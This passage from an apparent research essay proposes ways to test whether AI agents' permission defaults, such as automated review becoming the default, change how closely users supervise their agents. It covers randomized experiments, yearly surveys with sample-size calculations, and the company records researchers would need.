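Nobody can go back and survey users in early August, so a test of this change has to rely mainly on Anthropic's logs. Researchers could still survey users at a later stage. Anthropic said on 22 October that it would email Enterprise administrators before automated review became the default for their organisations, so researchers could interview employees there before and after the switch.

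Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago has studied a change of default in this way. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a post on Cursor's blog, reports that Sarkar compared organisations that were using Cursor before its agent became the default with others that weren't using it. The first group merged 39% more pull requests than the trend in the second would predict, and the share they later reversed didn't change significantly. A stable rate of reversals is mildly reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show how closely anyone read it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to estimate how adopting Cursor affected software projects' speed and quality.

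### Test 2: random defaults, then a different product

Random assignment removes most of these threats. Researchers could recruit people who have never used an agent and give them a programming agent for a month. The agent would start in Manual mode for a random half and with automated review for the rest. Some people in each half would also read a true statement about how most users run their agents. Everyone would then get an email agent from another company, with the same stated failure rate and no default mode, so they would have to choose one.

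If a default affects only the product it comes with, the groups should make similar choices in the second product. If people learn from the default what proper supervision is, those who started with automated review should choose fewer checks. They could also choose fewer checks because of habit or confidence carried over from the first product, so participants should also answer the questions about Maya. If a group checks its new agent less but rates her actions as the other groups do, it has probably not acquired a different norm.

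A company could run a similar experiment to test what happens when it removes a default. It would return a random sample of users to manual approval and count how many switched back.

Chiatti and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tried, a way to measure supervision during a task. They would record how much of the task a user delegates, what she checks afterwards, and whether she takes back control when something goes wrong. They want to analyse these together, because someone who delegates a lot but intervenes in time may be supervising better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing. This would meet a need, since according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), most studies examine people's intentions or self-reported use, not how they rely on AI in decisions that matter.

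Parts of the experiment have already been run. Yan randomly assigned most participants to a permission design, but only for one simulated day, so we can't tell whether a design would influence behaviour elsewhere.

In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) varied what participants were told about other people's behaviour. British participants imagined being a new consultant who had to ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. They read that their colleagues, or in other versions their manager, usually asked one or the other. They then read which one they had chosen, and that the client was unhappy with the result. Participants reported more regret when their choice went against the usual practice. They also regretted choosing AI more than choosing the analyst, but less so when using AI was normal. Whether the example came from colleagues or the manager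 made no significant difference.

This suggests that people can regret a failure less when they were following a common practice, which could be one reason they copy what others do. But participants only imagined their regret, and the AI in the story gave advice rather than acting. Participants also didn't make the choice themselves, so the experiment can't show whether expecting less regret changes what people choose.

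### Test 3: the same questions every year

Norms may take years to change, so researchers also need to survey people about the same situations every year. The survey would describe Maya's agent as making a mistake in one reply in 200 in both 2027 and 2030, no matter how much real agents had improved. If more people approved in 2030 of her sending its replies unread, the better record of real agents shouldn't be the reason.

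The survey item has to hold more than the failure rate constant, since the programmers Salerno and colleagues studied also adjusted their monitoring to the stakes and to the time they had. The item therefore states that Maya has time and can correct a mistake. Respondents may still doubt the stated failure rate, so the survey should ask how many mistakes they would expect. Some respondents could also read a version in which a human assistant writes the replies. If approval rose just as much in that version, people would have become more relaxed about delegation in general, not about agents in particular.

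The number of respondents depends on how small a change the survey should detect. For two separate samples, the number needed each year is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who approve in the two years. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 40% to 45%, this gives

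7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530 people a year

To reliably detect a rise of two points, a survey would need about 9,500 respondents a year. Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions were answered by 107 people. With that many respondents a year, a survey could reliably detect only a rise of about 19 points or more.

Surveying the same people each time requires fewer respondents because stable differences between them cancel out. If 15% of them start to approve and 10% stop, approval again rises by five points, but a panel of about 780 is enough to detect the change. If a quarter drop out between the two rounds, the panel should start with about 1,040. People who answer the same questions every year may start to think about agents more than others do, so each round should include some new respondents for comparison.

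The panel could also measure how people judge carelessness after something has gone wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidents involving AI, such as a loss of data. The jurors could blame the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, or the AI, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI. When the researchers told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked again, they often moved the AI's share to the user or the victim.

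A yearly survey has to list the same parties who can be at fault each time. Suppose respondents give the user 50% of the blame, the AI 20% and everyone else 30%. If next year's survey leaves out the AI and respondents divide its share in proportion, the user's share rises to 62.5%. People would seem to have become stricter about careless users, when only the answer options had changed. Respondents should also judge cases in which nothing went wrong, since people may condemn a harmful accident without objecting to the practice behind it.

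### What only the companies know

Outside researchers can run the survey and the experiment themselves, but to study the change of default, they need records that only the company has.

| What researchers would need | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| Each user's permission mode in early and later sessions | Average auto-approval rates for newer and more experienced users |
| Which users had pinned a mode before 14 August | How many had written their own allow rules by June |
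| How many left automated review after it became the default | No figure in its announcement or the October update |
| How long users look at a prompt before answering | That they approve 97% of prompts |
| The share of all sessions flagged for review in each mode | How many of the flagged sessions contained serious harm |

Companies can share such records without publishing them. Cursor gave Sarkar data on tens of thousands of users, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Both studies are about how much people produce with AI, but researchers could use the same kind of access to study permission settings.

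Even full access to one company's records wouldn't show what its users do with other companies' agents. Volunteers could provide this information by publishing their sessions with several agents, as the developers in the SWE-chat collection do. However, people who know others can read their logs may supervise their agents more carefully than usual.
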